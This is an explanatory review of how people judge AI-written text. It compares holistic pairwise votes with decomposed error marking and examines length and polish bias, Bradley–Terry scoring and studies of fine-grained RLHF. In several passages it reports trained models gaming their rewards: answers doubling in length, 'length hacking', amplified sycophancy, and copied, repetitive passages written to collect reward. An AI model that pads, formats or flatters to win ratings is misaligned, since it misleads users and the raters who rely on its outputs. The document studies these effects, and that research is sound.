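# Decomposed annotation and holistic comparison of AI-written text

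## How people are asked to judge a text, and why length and polish sway them

Developers ask people to judge the writing of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because computers have no reliable test for it. A computer can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check an explanation or a letter of advice in a comparable way. Developers use the judgments to rank models against one another and to help train the next model.

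The usual method is holistic comparison, also called pairwise preference or comparative judgment, in which a rater sees two texts and says which is better overall. Decomposed annotation covers any protocol that replaces this overall verdict with several smaller judgments. People split the verdict because they suspect it rewards the wrong things. Length bias is a preference for longer text beyond what its content justifies, and polish bias is the same kind of preference for fluent, confident or well-formatted text. Splitting the verdict may reduce both biases, but it can also take more of the raters' time and change how much they agree with each other, so experiments are needed to choose between the methods.

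### From choices to scores

Compar:IA, a public website of the French government, uses holistic comparison. A visitor types any question, and two unnamed models answer side by side (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). The visitor reads both answers, continues the conversation if they wish, and votes. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes.

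Paid raters often get a finer scale. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". It also describes an eight-point scale with no tie, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used in its early work. Anthropic still reduced each answer to a binary label, chosen or rejected, before training. Comparing answers is appealing because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

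Turning a pile of choices into scores takes a statistical model. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every text (or every language model) a hidden strength *r* and sets the chance that A beats B at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

The predicted odds depend only on the gap between the two strengths. Suppose 75 of 100 raters choose text A over text B. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If 60 of 100 choose B over C, that gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The model can then predict how A would compare with C, even if nobody has judged that pair. The gap between them is the sum, ln 4.5, or about 1.50, so the odds are 4.5 to 1 and A should win 82% of the time.

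The prediction holds only if each text has a single strength. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert points out that preferences often depend on framing and, on complex material, can be circular, so that a reader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Votes cover only the texts that somebody compared, but training needs scores for many new ones. A reward model supplies these scores. It is a neural network that reads a prompt with an answer and produces a single number. *Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe. Each training example contains a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. Training adjusts the network until its numbers, put into the Bradley–Terry formula, make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to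 write answers that score high, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert objects that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste.

### Four ways to split the judgment

Take an invented question, "Who first reached the South Pole, and when?", and an invented answer:

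Roald Amundsen led the first expedition to reach the South Pole, arriving on 14 December 1912 with four companions. Antarctica is the coldest continent.

The year is wrong (it was 1911), and nobody asked about the climate. The four main decomposed protocols would handle the answer as follows.

| Protocol | What the rater does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Error spans | Marks each stretch of text that contains an error, usually with an error type | "1912": factual error. Last sentence: irrelevant |
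| Atomic claims | Checks short statements one by one, each carrying a single piece of information | Amundsen led the first expedition there: true. It arrived on 14 December 1912: false. He had four companions: true. Antarctica is the coldest continent: true |
| Attribute ratings | Scores named qualities, here from 1 to 5 | Correctness 2, fluency 5, concision 3 |
| Rubric | Applies a list of criteria that someone wrote in advance | Names Amundsen: 2 of 2 points. Gives December 1911: 0 of 2. Keeps to the question: 0 of 1 |

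Each protocol produces several small results, and an aggregation rule, or formula, combines them into one score or ranking. The choice of rule can change the score a lot. This answer gets 75% if the score is the share of its claims that are true, but 2 points of 5, or 40%, on the rubric.

The protocols also differ in how much checking they require. A rater who goes claim by claim has to decide whether the date 1912 is right. A rater using the rubric can see the correct date there. A rater scoring attributes gives a number for correctness, but can base it on an overall impression of the text without checking the facts, a tendency known as the halo effect.

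### What a rater sees first

In a holistic comparison, a rater might see the same answer beside a shorter one, "Roald Amundsen, in December 1911." To choose correctly, the rater has to notice that the years differ and look one of them up. The longer answer's friendly opening, exact day and greater length are obvious without any checking. A rater who doesn't check the year therefore has good reason to pick the longer answer, even though its year is wrong.

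Psychologists describe this kind of judgment with the lens model, which *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies to AI answers. A reader cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly and infers it from visible cues. Length is a reasonable cue, since a longer text often does contain more, and it is easier to judge than the content. Voters on compar:IA are unpaid, and the median answer there is 691 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a voter who wanted to check everything would have to verify two texts of about that length. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), a smaller study with paid raters, recorded an average of 79 seconds per trial, in which a rater saw a conversation and scored two replies to it. That is enough time to read short replies but hardly enough to research them.

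Broukhim and colleagues also had other raters listen to the same replies as speech. Longer replies earned higher ratings in both forms, but the effect was stronger for text than for speech (coefficients of 4.92 and 3.52 on a 100-point scale). This fits the idea that length raises ratings partly because readers can see it at a glance, although the difference between the two forms only just reached statistical significance.

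### Length and style in recent votes

The largest recent measurement comes from *What Wins a Vote* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed 137,293 French-language compar:IA votes with a clear winner. It extended the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each language model, by adding a term for each difference in presentation between the two answers. The coefficient on length therefore measures the association between length and winning after accounting for which model wrote each answer.

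In the full analysis, an answer that was one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning. The same increase in bold text went with 11.0% higher odds, and in variety of vocabulary with 16.8%. These effects on a single vote are modest. In an otherwise even contest, 8.3% higher odds mean winning 52% of the time. Length mattered much more among short answers, where the odds were 44.6% higher, than among answers above the median length, where they were 6.3% higher. The effects add up across a leaderboard, so adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more.

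In votes cast after a single question, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 3.1% in conversations of two or more turns. Voters may rely on formatting until they have better evidence about a model. However, voters choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

Other collections of human judgments also favour longer text. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly three such collections encourage particular traits, with positive numbers for traits that raters favoured. "More verbose" scored positive in all three, from 0.16 in public arena votes to 0.34 in the MultiPref dataset, and "more concise" scored negative in all three. The preference for bold and italics was less consistent, at 0.17 in MultiPref and only 0.01 in PRISM, a set of ratings collected in late 2023.

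Chen and colleagues used the PRISM dataset to compare what people say they want with what they reward. Its 1,396 participants first rated how much seven qualities mattered to them, and put helpfulness and factual accuracy at the top. They then scored 29,347 answers. The survey had not asked about length, formatting or the wording of refusals, but these were at least as closely tied to the scores as text-based measures of the qualities people had named. Those measures are crude, so a weak link between measured factuality and the scores may reflect a poor measure more than careless reading. Participants whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more, which suggests that part of the preference for length is real.

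### Telling bias from a fair taste for fuller answers

A rater who prefers a longer answer because it explains more is judging properly. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, distinguishes this preference from length bias using school mathematics, where a writer can shorten or pad a solution and leave it correct. Its standard allows length to matter, but length alone should not change the score when correctness stays fixed. Above all, padding should not raise a wrong answer's score above a right one's.

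Votes alone cannot show whether a rater is biased toward length or is rewarding the extra content in longer texts. Suppose a rater's impression of a text is *q* + *bℓ*, where *q* is the quality of its content, *ℓ* is its length and *b* is the rater's length bias. Longer texts tend to contain more, so write *q* = *cℓ* + *u*, where *c* is the value that extra text adds on average and *u* is the part of quality unrelated to length. The impression is then (*b* + *c*)*ℓ* + *u*. We can estimate the sum *b* + *c* from votes, but not *b* and *c* separately. An unbiased rater whose longer texts are all substance can vote exactly like a biased rater whose longer texts are all padding, and more votes of the same kind would not distinguish them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many different reward functions explain the same preference data,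 whatever the sample size.

Votes alone cannot show whether the influence of style is pure bias, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared model rankings based on votes with rankings on seven independent tests of capability. If style were pure bias, removing its influence should have brought the vote ranking closer to the test rankings. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less than the raw one with all seven tests, although none of the differences was large enough to be conclusive. The adjustment may have removed some information about quality along with the bias.

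*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, a controlled experiment. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each result to undo the exaggeration, so both texts in a pair were its rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, they slightly preferred the text without the exaggeration (the correlation between the feature's presence and their choice was −0.12). Lists were an exception, and appealed to people more in these pairs than in ordinary data.

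The result is only partly reassuring, because the raters on most of the features had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them read more closely than arena voters do. Researchers have also manipulated length directly, in a length-reversal test with lawyers as expert raters.

### What training does with a small skew

The same experiment also scored the pairs with reward models, and the scores correlated with the exaggerated features at +0.36. The raters' labels explain part of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from those reward models' training data. Raters had chosen the answer with list structure 65.5% of the time when only one answer used it, and the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time when only one used it. Yet on the rewritten pairs that tested jargon, the trained reward models went against the human majority more than half the time.

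The second stage, in which the language model learns to score high, can enlarge a skew much further. Lamparth and colleagues give the formula for the best possible outcome of that training: an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e* to the power of (reward ÷ *β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.2. Suppose the language model wrote the long and short versions equally often before training, and *β* is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the long version by *e*², or about 7.4, so the model writes it 88% of the time. With half the penalty, it writes the long version 98% of the time.

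Experiments from 2023 showed the pattern in real systems. Eisenstein and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The summaries that raters preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected, but the models' summaries doubled in length after RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) reported that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains from RLHF.

It is less clear where the skew begins. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that optimisation can amplify a model's tendency to agree with the user but cannot create it, so the tendency must come from the learned reward and, behind that, from the raters' preferences. Tracing it to the raters assumes an ideal reward model with unlimited data, and real reward models can introduce errors of their own. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list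 form rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the preferred answers were lists, and lists were just as common among the rejected answers. They suggest that reward models extrapolate badly to text unlike their training data, and that several models can make the same mistake.

Penalising length is the obvious remedy, though it can replace one bias with another, such as overconfidence.

### Agreement between raters, and its limits

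Researchers usually judge a protocol by whether raters agree. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It flatters easy tasks, since two people who toss coins over pairs of texts will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If two raters judge 100 pairs, agree on 70, and each pick the left-hand text half the time, their chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Broukhim and colleagues cite earlier work with raw agreement of 73–77% on summaries and 63% on helpful and harmless answers. If chance agreement is again 0.5, the kappas are about 0.46 to 0.54 for summaries and 0.26 for the answers.

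High agreement does not prove that raters track quality. Two raters who always choose the longer text will agree on every pair and have a kappa of 1, even if they read neither text. Adding raters does not solve this problem. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, the reliability of ratings of written replies (how far scores reflect the replies and not the individual rater) rose from 0.24 for a single rater to 0.74 for the average of about nine. Averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks, but any preference for length that all nine raters shared would remain.

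In their comparison of text and speech, the panel of listeners was about as reliable as the panel of readers, at 0.81, and both judged the same words. Yet the two panels preferred the same reply on only 53 of 100 prompts. Many of the pairs were close, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only clear wins, so noise explains some of the disagreement. Even so, two panels can be equally consistent internally and still disagree about which text is better.

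## Marking errors in answers and training a model on the marks

Two raters who disagree about which of two answers is better may still agree that a particular sentence is false. Before 2023, researchers evaluating machine-written text were already using this kind of agreement by asking raters to mark where a text goes wrong and how. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used such marks to train a language model. The approach in this section comes from their method, Fine-Grained RLHF. They also collected ordinary preferences from the same raters on the same questions and trained a second model on those, so the two kinds of judgment can be compared.

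### What the raters marked

The task was to answer factual questions that have more than one reading, such as "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that year, so a good answer names both. The model received each question with some Wikipedia passages and wrote a short explanatory answer. Answers that people wrote to the same questions averaged about 65 words.

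Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large, a small language model by today's standards, to imitate 1,000 human answers. The model then answered the other 2,853 training questions, and raters marked the errors in one answer to each. The questions, answers and marks make up a dataset called QA-Feedback. The researchers recruited the raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 15 people after reviewing about 70 trial submissions.

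Raters highlighted whatever stretch of text contained an error. The researchers then assigned the highlights to fixed units, which differ by type of error:

| Error type | What counts as an error | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text | Sub-sentence (a piece between commas or semicolons) |
| Facts | Statements that contradict the passages or do not appear in them | Sentence |
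| Completeness | Missing information that the answer should contain | Whole answer |

Relevance errors took priority, so nobody checked whether text marked as irrelevant was true. Raters also identified the passage sentences that contained any missing information, then rewrote the answer to correct everything they had marked.

Raters could see a human-written reference answer, and the instructions told them to treat background as crucial only if the reference had used it. Other background was irrelevant, even if true and interesting. In an ordinary comparison, each rater decides whether an extra paragraph improves the answer or pads it. Here that judgment depended mostly on the reference, which could plausibly reduce length bias.

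Relevance errors made up 76% of the marked spans and factual errors 24%, though the priority rule inflates the relevance figure. Only about 1% of errors were incoherent text. Raters also judged 75% of the answers incomplete, which means many answers were both padded and incomplete.

### How the marks become a reward

Wu and colleagues trained three reward models, one for each type of error. Each model uses Longformer, a neural network built to read long inputs.

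The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input and gives each sub-sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The facts model also takes the passages as input and scores each sentence the same way. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single number. The researchers trained it on pairs of answers that a program ranked using the raters' corrections. The program matched each piece of a corrected answer to the closest passage sentence to list the sentences a complete answer should draw on. It then made the same kind of list for each of four newly sampled answers and ranked the answers by how well their lists matched the first one. This produced 6,821 training pairs without anyone reading the new answers.

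During training, the language model writes an answer one token at a time. The reward for the token at position *t* is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T^k_j)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

*k* is the type of error, and *j* numbers the units of that type in the answer *y* to the question *x*. 𝟙 equals 1 when the token is the last one in its unit and 0 otherwise, so the model gets each score as soon as it finishes the unit. *R* is the reward model's score, and *w* is the weight the researchers gave to that type: 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term penalizes drift from the starting model by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to the token *a*, given the text so far *s*.

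The invented answer about the South Pole shows how the sum works. Suppose the passages mention Antarctica's climate and the reward models make no mistakes.

| Text the model has just written | Relevance score | Facts score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Roald Amundsen led the first expedition to reach the South Pole," | +1 | Sentence unfinished | +0.3 |
| "arriving on 14 December 1912 with four companions." | +1 | −1 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
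| "Antarctica is the coldest continent." | −1 | +1 | −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2 |

The total is 0.3, before the completeness score and the drift penalty. Without the irrelevant last sentence, the total would be 0.1. The rater's mark lowered the reward for that sentence, but the penalty for irrelevance was smaller than the reward for being true.

### The model trained on preferences

For the comparison arm, the same raters saw four answers to each question and, for each of the six pairs, chose the better answer or declared a tie. The researchers dropped the ties, about one pair in eight, and trained a reward model on the remaining 14,981 pairs. The model gives one score at the end of each answer.

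The raters who made these comparisons had passed the error-marking trial, could see the reference answer, and were told to base their choice on all the errors they could find, though they did not have to mark them. Length and polish probably influenced their votes less than they influence votes on a public website, so the experiment may understate the advantage of marking over quick, unguided comparison.

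The reward model trained on preferences predicted the raters' choice in 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs. Wu and colleagues take the gap as support for their view that an overall judgment of a long answer is more ambiguous than a judgment about one kind of error. The gap could also arise because a program ranked the completeness pairs by a fixed rule, which is easier to learn than human choices.

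The accuracies of the other two models also need a baseline. The facts model was right 77.8% of the time, but about 68% of the sentences in its training data had no factual error, so always answering "no error" would do fairly well. The relevance model was right 69.6% of the time on nearly balanced data. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of its mistakes, all of which concerned background information, where it is hardest to say how much an answer should contain.

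A reward model's accuracy may also be a poor guide to how well it trains a language model. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models of three sizes with QA-Feedback reward models of varying accuracy. The moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models. The researchers scored the results with other reward models rather than human judges, so the finding is tentative.

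### The evaluation on 200 questions

Wu and colleagues asked the same raters to evaluate answers to 200 test questions. The model trained on marks made fewer factual and relevance errors than the model trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete on 39 questions (19.5%) and less complete on 19 (9.5%), with ties on the rest. If the two models gave equally complete answers overall, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

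These measures are biased towards the model trained on marks, because the raters used the same marking protocol that had produced its training data, with the same definitions of relevance and crucial background. The automatic evaluation is even more biased, because it used the three reward models that had guided the training. ROUGE, a more independent score that measures how many words an answer shares with the human-written one, is nearly the same for the two models (49.93 for marks and 49.84 for preferences).

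Raters also compared the answers overall, the kind of judgment the other model had learned from. Of 200 questions, they rated the model trained on marks better on 61 (30.5%), worse on 49 (24.5%) and tied on 90 (45%). It won 55% of the 110 questions that had a winner, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 65%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in ten.

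The overall comparison therefore suggests that the model trained on marks was not much worse than the other model by the standard the other model was trained to meet, but it does not establish that the model trained on marks was better. That model also made fewer errors of the kinds that raters marked.

Wu and colleagues also trained another model on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions. Earlier annotators had needed about 15 minutes to write each answer, compared with 6 minutes for marking. The model trained on marks still made fewer factual errors, and its answers were more complete on 22% of the questions and less complete on 17%. Marking can evidently teach a model something that imitating human answers does not.

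### Separating the marks from the timing

The two reward schemes rely on different kinds of judgment and also give rewards at different times. One gives three kinds of reward at many points in the answer, while the other gives a single score at the end. Better performance could come from the narrower questions, the earlier rewards, or both.

In another experiment in the paper, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of reward timing alone by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write less toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, so raters marked nothing new. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus its toxicity with the sentence added.

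In the second version, the intermediate values cancel when the sentence rewards are added up. If the toxicity goes from 0.1 to 0.4 and then to 0.3, the rewards are −0.3 and +0.1, and their total of −0.2 equals the starting value minus the final one. The two versions therefore rank complete texts in the same way, and adding sentences does not in itself raise the reward. The sentence rewards still lowered the toxicity score to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single reward and 0.192 for GPT-2 before training. The researchers tuned each version separately and used a weaker drift penalty for the sentence rewards (0.1 against 0.3), which may explain part of the difference.

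A model can learn faster when the reward marks where the problem is, even if the total judgment stays the same. Finer splitting does not always help, though. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), rewards for single sentences or tokens generally failed to improve on one reward for the whole answer. The paper did report gains from rewarding segments, a unit between a token and a sentence, without "length hacking", in which a model writes longer text to collect more reward.

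### What happened to length

With all three reward models, answers to the development questions (a set held back for tuning) averaged 101.8 units, about 5% longer than the starting model's 96.7. Wu and colleagues do not name the unit, but it is almost certainly tokens, since the starting model imitated answers of about 65 words. They also removed one reward model at a time. Without the relevance model, the average rose to 179.3, close to the limit of 200 tokens, and the answers copied large parts of the passages and repeated themselves. Without the facts model, the average fell to 78.1, and the answers were direct and often contained invented claims. Without the completeness model, the average fell to 93.9.

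The reward formula helps explain why the relevance model mattered so much. The facts score adds 0.5 for every sentence that passes, so a model can raise its reward by copying another true sentence from the passages. Only the relevance score penalizes such a sentence. For example, a true but irrelevant sentence with two sub-sentences gains 0.5 for its facts and loses the relevance weight twice. Wu and colleagues trained models with different relevance weights, keeping the other weights fixed, and the average answer length on the test questions changed with the size of this penalty.

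| Relevance weight | Reward for a true, irrelevant sentence with two sub-sentences | Average answer length | Sub-sentences scored as relevant | Sentences scored as factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 74.9 | 63.7% | 76.0% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 98.7 | 51.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.2 | +0.1 | 109.6 | 42.5% | 86.0% |

The raters' marks were the same in all three rows, but the length of the answers changed by almost half because the researchers changed one weight. In this method, the aggregation rule affects length as much as the raters' marks do, and whoever sets the weights decides how to balance brevity against completeness. This can be an advantage, since the developer can see and adjust the weights, whereas a preference for length in a holistic reward is hard to see or remove.

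Wu and colleagues do not report the length of answers from the model trained on preferences, so there is only indirect evidence on whether marking reduced length bias. The preference-trained model's answers were more complete than the starting model's but had more irrelevant and repeated text, as would be expected if they were longer. Singhal found in three settings, including question answering, that training on holistic rewards lengthened answers. In the only example Wu and colleagues print with a clear difference, about the Canadian prime minister, the starting model wrote 27 words, the model trained on marks wrote 57, and the model trained on preferences wrote 71, including an unneeded sentence about when Meighen led his party. They chose the example to illustrate errors, so it is weak evidence about average length.

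*ALaRM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a contrary result on the same questions. It reused the starting model and the three reward models from the earlier study and added a general-purpose reward model that gives each answer one overall score. A model trained on the overall reward wrote answers averaging 87.8 tokens, compared with 116.8 for a model trained only on the facts reward and 98.5 for one trained on the sum of the two. The overall reward came from outside QA-Feedback, so the result does not fill the gap in the earlier paper, but it shows that splitting a judgment can lengthen text when the parts reward each additional sentence.

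### How far the raters agreed

Two raters marked the same answer for 300 of the questions. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so Wu and colleagues measured agreement on fixed units of text instead. Raters gave the same label to 83% of sub-sentences for relevance, 92% of sentences for facts and 85% of answers for completeness.

The paper doesn't correct these figures for chance, but its appendix gives enough information to estimate chance agreement. If each rater finds an error in a share *p* of the units, they agree by chance on *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of them. The training data contain 7,379 sub-sentences with a relevance error and 8,059 without, so *p* is 0.48. For facts, the counts are 1,600 and 3,411, so *p* is 0.32.

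| Judgment | Raw agreement | Share with an error | Chance agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a sub-sentence | 83% | 48% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Facts in a sentence | 92% | 32% | 57% | 0.82 |
| Completeness of an answer | 85% | 75% | 63% | 0.60 |

The kappa estimate for factual errors is probably too high. The training data leave out sentences that contain only a relevance error, but the 92% agreement figure may include them. If so, factual errors would be rarer among the sentences the raters labelled than in the training data, and chance agreement would be higher. If 20% of the labelled sentences had factual errors, kappa would be 0.75.

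All three values are higher than the rough figures of 0.26 to 0.54 for holistic comparisons in earlier work. But the studies used different texts and raters, so the gap can't be attributed to the protocol alone. Wu and colleagues state that their raters agreed more on each type of error than on comparisons, and attribute this to more concrete definitions. They give no figure for agreement on the comparisons, so the paper doesn't show how large the difference was.

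Raters agreed less on relevance and completeness than on facts. A rater can check a fact against the passages, but relevance and completeness depend on how much an answer should include. Even with a reference answer on the screen, raters disagreed about the relevance of about one sub-sentence in six. Splitting the judgment therefore left some disagreement about length, but confined it to questions that the researchers could define and measure separately.

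### What a mark costs

Marking errors and comparing answers each took about 6 minutes per question, and raters earned about $1.65 for either. Wu and colleagues conclude that marking costs no more than comparing. This is true per question, but a rater marking errors read one answer, found evidence in the passages and wrote a correction, while a rater comparing answers read four and made six choices.

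| | Marking errors | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers covered per question | 1 | 4 |
| Time per answer | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Pay per answer | $1.65 | $0.41 |
| Usable training pairs per question | 2.4 (completeness only) | 5.3 |
| Time per training pair | 2.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Other labels per question | 7.2 | 0 |

The table is calculated from the numbers of labels and pairs in the paper. Marking took four times as long per answer and more than twice as long per training pair. It also produced about 5.4 relevance labels and 1.8 factual labels for each question. If these labels and the pairs count equally, the session produced nearly ten training labels, or one every 38 seconds. But a label for one sub-sentence carries less information than a choice between two answers, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

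The two models can be compared fairly because each was trained on about 285 hours of rating. The one trained on marks made fewer marked errors and was about as good overall as the one trained on comparisons. Comparisons are better for someone who only needs to rank many answers quickly, because marking one answer takes as long as comparing four.

Raters spent part of their 6 minutes rewriting, and the paper gives no separate time for this step. The rewrite was necessary for the completeness model. A protocol that used only the highlights would probably be faster.

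### Letting the model do the rewriting

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had people mark the answers but had the language model do the rewriting. They collected restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about each document. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote two answers to each question.

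Raters highlighted the parts they liked or disliked in both answers, ticked reasons from a list, and then said which answer they preferred. The list came from a pilot in which three other people explained their marks in their own words. It has 19 reasons for disliking a span, including "It's too wordy", "It repeats itself unnecessarily" and "It lacks depth or useful detail".

The final set had 277 marked answers, with 1,303 disliked spans (4.7 per answer on average) and only 145 liked ones. Llama then revised each answer one disliked span at a time, from left to right, using the rater's reasons. Each revision became the preferred answer in a training pair with the version before it, so an answer with three disliked spans yielded three pairs, and the full set yielded 1,303.

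A program rejected chains in which a step changed more than one part of the text, and the model tried again. No person checked that each version was better than the one before. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some middle versions may be worse, because a half-revised answer can be inconsistent in style or purpose.

They then trained Llama directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model. They also trained versions on ordinary A/B choices, on the first revision only, and on pairs of the original answer and its final revision. Four people judged 263 comparisons between the models' answers to 40 new questions. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry strengths rescaled so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

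| Training data | Training pairs | Elo rating | Predicted win rate of the stepwise model against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 0 | 1383 | 81% |
| A/B choices | 277 | 1465 | 73% |
| First revision only | 277 | 1525 | 65% |
| Original and final revision | 277 | 1612 | 53% |
| Stepwise revisions, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 52% |
| Stepwise revisions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | |

The paper presents the rise from 1612 to 1634 alongside the 9% extra annotation time, but these figures come from different comparisons. The model at 1612 learned from pairs of original and final revisions, which needed the same marks as the stepwise pairs, so going from 1612 to 1634 took no extra annotation time. That rise corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, and the difference is not statistically significant. Adding marks to an A/B choice takes the extra 9% of time, and the corresponding improvement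 is from 1465 to 1634, or a win rate of 73%.

That larger gain is also uncertain. The researchers tested seven models, including one trained only to imitate the final revisions, which makes 21 pairs with only about 12 human comparisons each. Human raters put the stepwise model 169 points ahead of the A/B model, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of 51% to 81%. A language model used as an automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons and put the gap at 253 points.

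Most of the gain came from having revised answers at all. Cutting the stepwise pairs from 1,303 to 277 lowered the rating by only 14 points. The number of training pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much a model learns from the marks.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the human marks. Llama might have improved its answers by rereading them without any marks. The researchers did not test having the model criticize its own answers, which they mention as an open question. The other trained models were also first trained to imitate the final revisions, while the A/B model skipped this step. That training alone left the model slightly below the original Llama, at 1377, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

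### Why marking added so little time

Rating a pair of answers with marks, reasons and a final choice took 455 seconds on average, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a simple A/B choice. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that most of the work is reading a hard question and two long answers, which a careful comparison also requires.

This is compatible with the 2023 study, where marking took four times as long per answer. Raters in that study compared four short answers to each question, which spread the time spent reading the question and passages over four answers, and those who marked errors also had to write a correction. In the 2025 study, both protocols covered the same two answers, the raters ticked boxes, and a model did the writing. Marking adds little time when raters have to read closely anyway, but it would add far more where they would otherwise skim, as voters on a website may do.

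By the paper's count, an A/B choice produces one training pair per 419 seconds, while the full protocol produces 10.4 pairs per 455 seconds, or one every 44 seconds. This ninefold advantage is less impressive than it sounds because having more pairs has only a small effect, and the researchers warn against simply counting pairs.

When four raters worked on the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on A/B choices (kappa 0.47) but hardly at all on the exact spans they marked and the reasons they gave. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that raters were not told to mark everything, so one rater could skip a fault that another marked and still accept it as a fault. This is plausible, but they did not test it by showing raters each other's marks.

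In both studies, raters seldom highlighted the same stretch of text. The high agreement in QA-Feedback depends on two features that the later protocol lacked: raters had to look for every error of a defined type, and the researchers measured agreement on units they had set themselves. Freely chosen marks may still be useful for revising an answer, because the model can act on a single valid complaint. They are less suitable for scoring, because a text's score would depend on which rater read it.

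### Length bias without a direct measurement

Neither study measured length bias directly, and neither tested for polish bias, which would require varying a text's fluency or formatting while keeping its content the same.

*BA-DPO* (2026) gives a first direct measure of how often people prefer longer answers, using human comparisons in the MultiPref dataset. In 58.7% of the comparisons that had a winner, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer answer won 73% of those comparisons. The 73% figure mixes length bias with a fair preference for fuller answers, but researchers could compute it for two protocols on the same texts to see whether splitting the judgment lowers it.

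*Merge and Guide* (2025), which reuses the 2023 QA-Feedback data, describes public files with marks on the first of four answers to each question and preferences over all four. Anyone could use the preferences to count how often the longer answer won. But the marks cover only the first answer, so they can't be used to rank the same pairs and compare the result with the preferences.

In the 2025 study, the rewriting instructions told the model to keep each edit roughly as long as the text it replaced, unless the rater's complaint called for a change. If the model complied, the preferred version in a training pair was seldom much longer than the other, so training on the pairs would do little to encourage longer answers. In the printed example, the model complied only loosely. One edit cut an introductory sentence from an answer about a nacho restaurant, and another replaced one sentence about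 toppings with two longer ones. The paper reports no lengths for the revisions or for the trained models' answers, and the people who judged the final models made holistic comparisons, which may themselves have favored longer answers.

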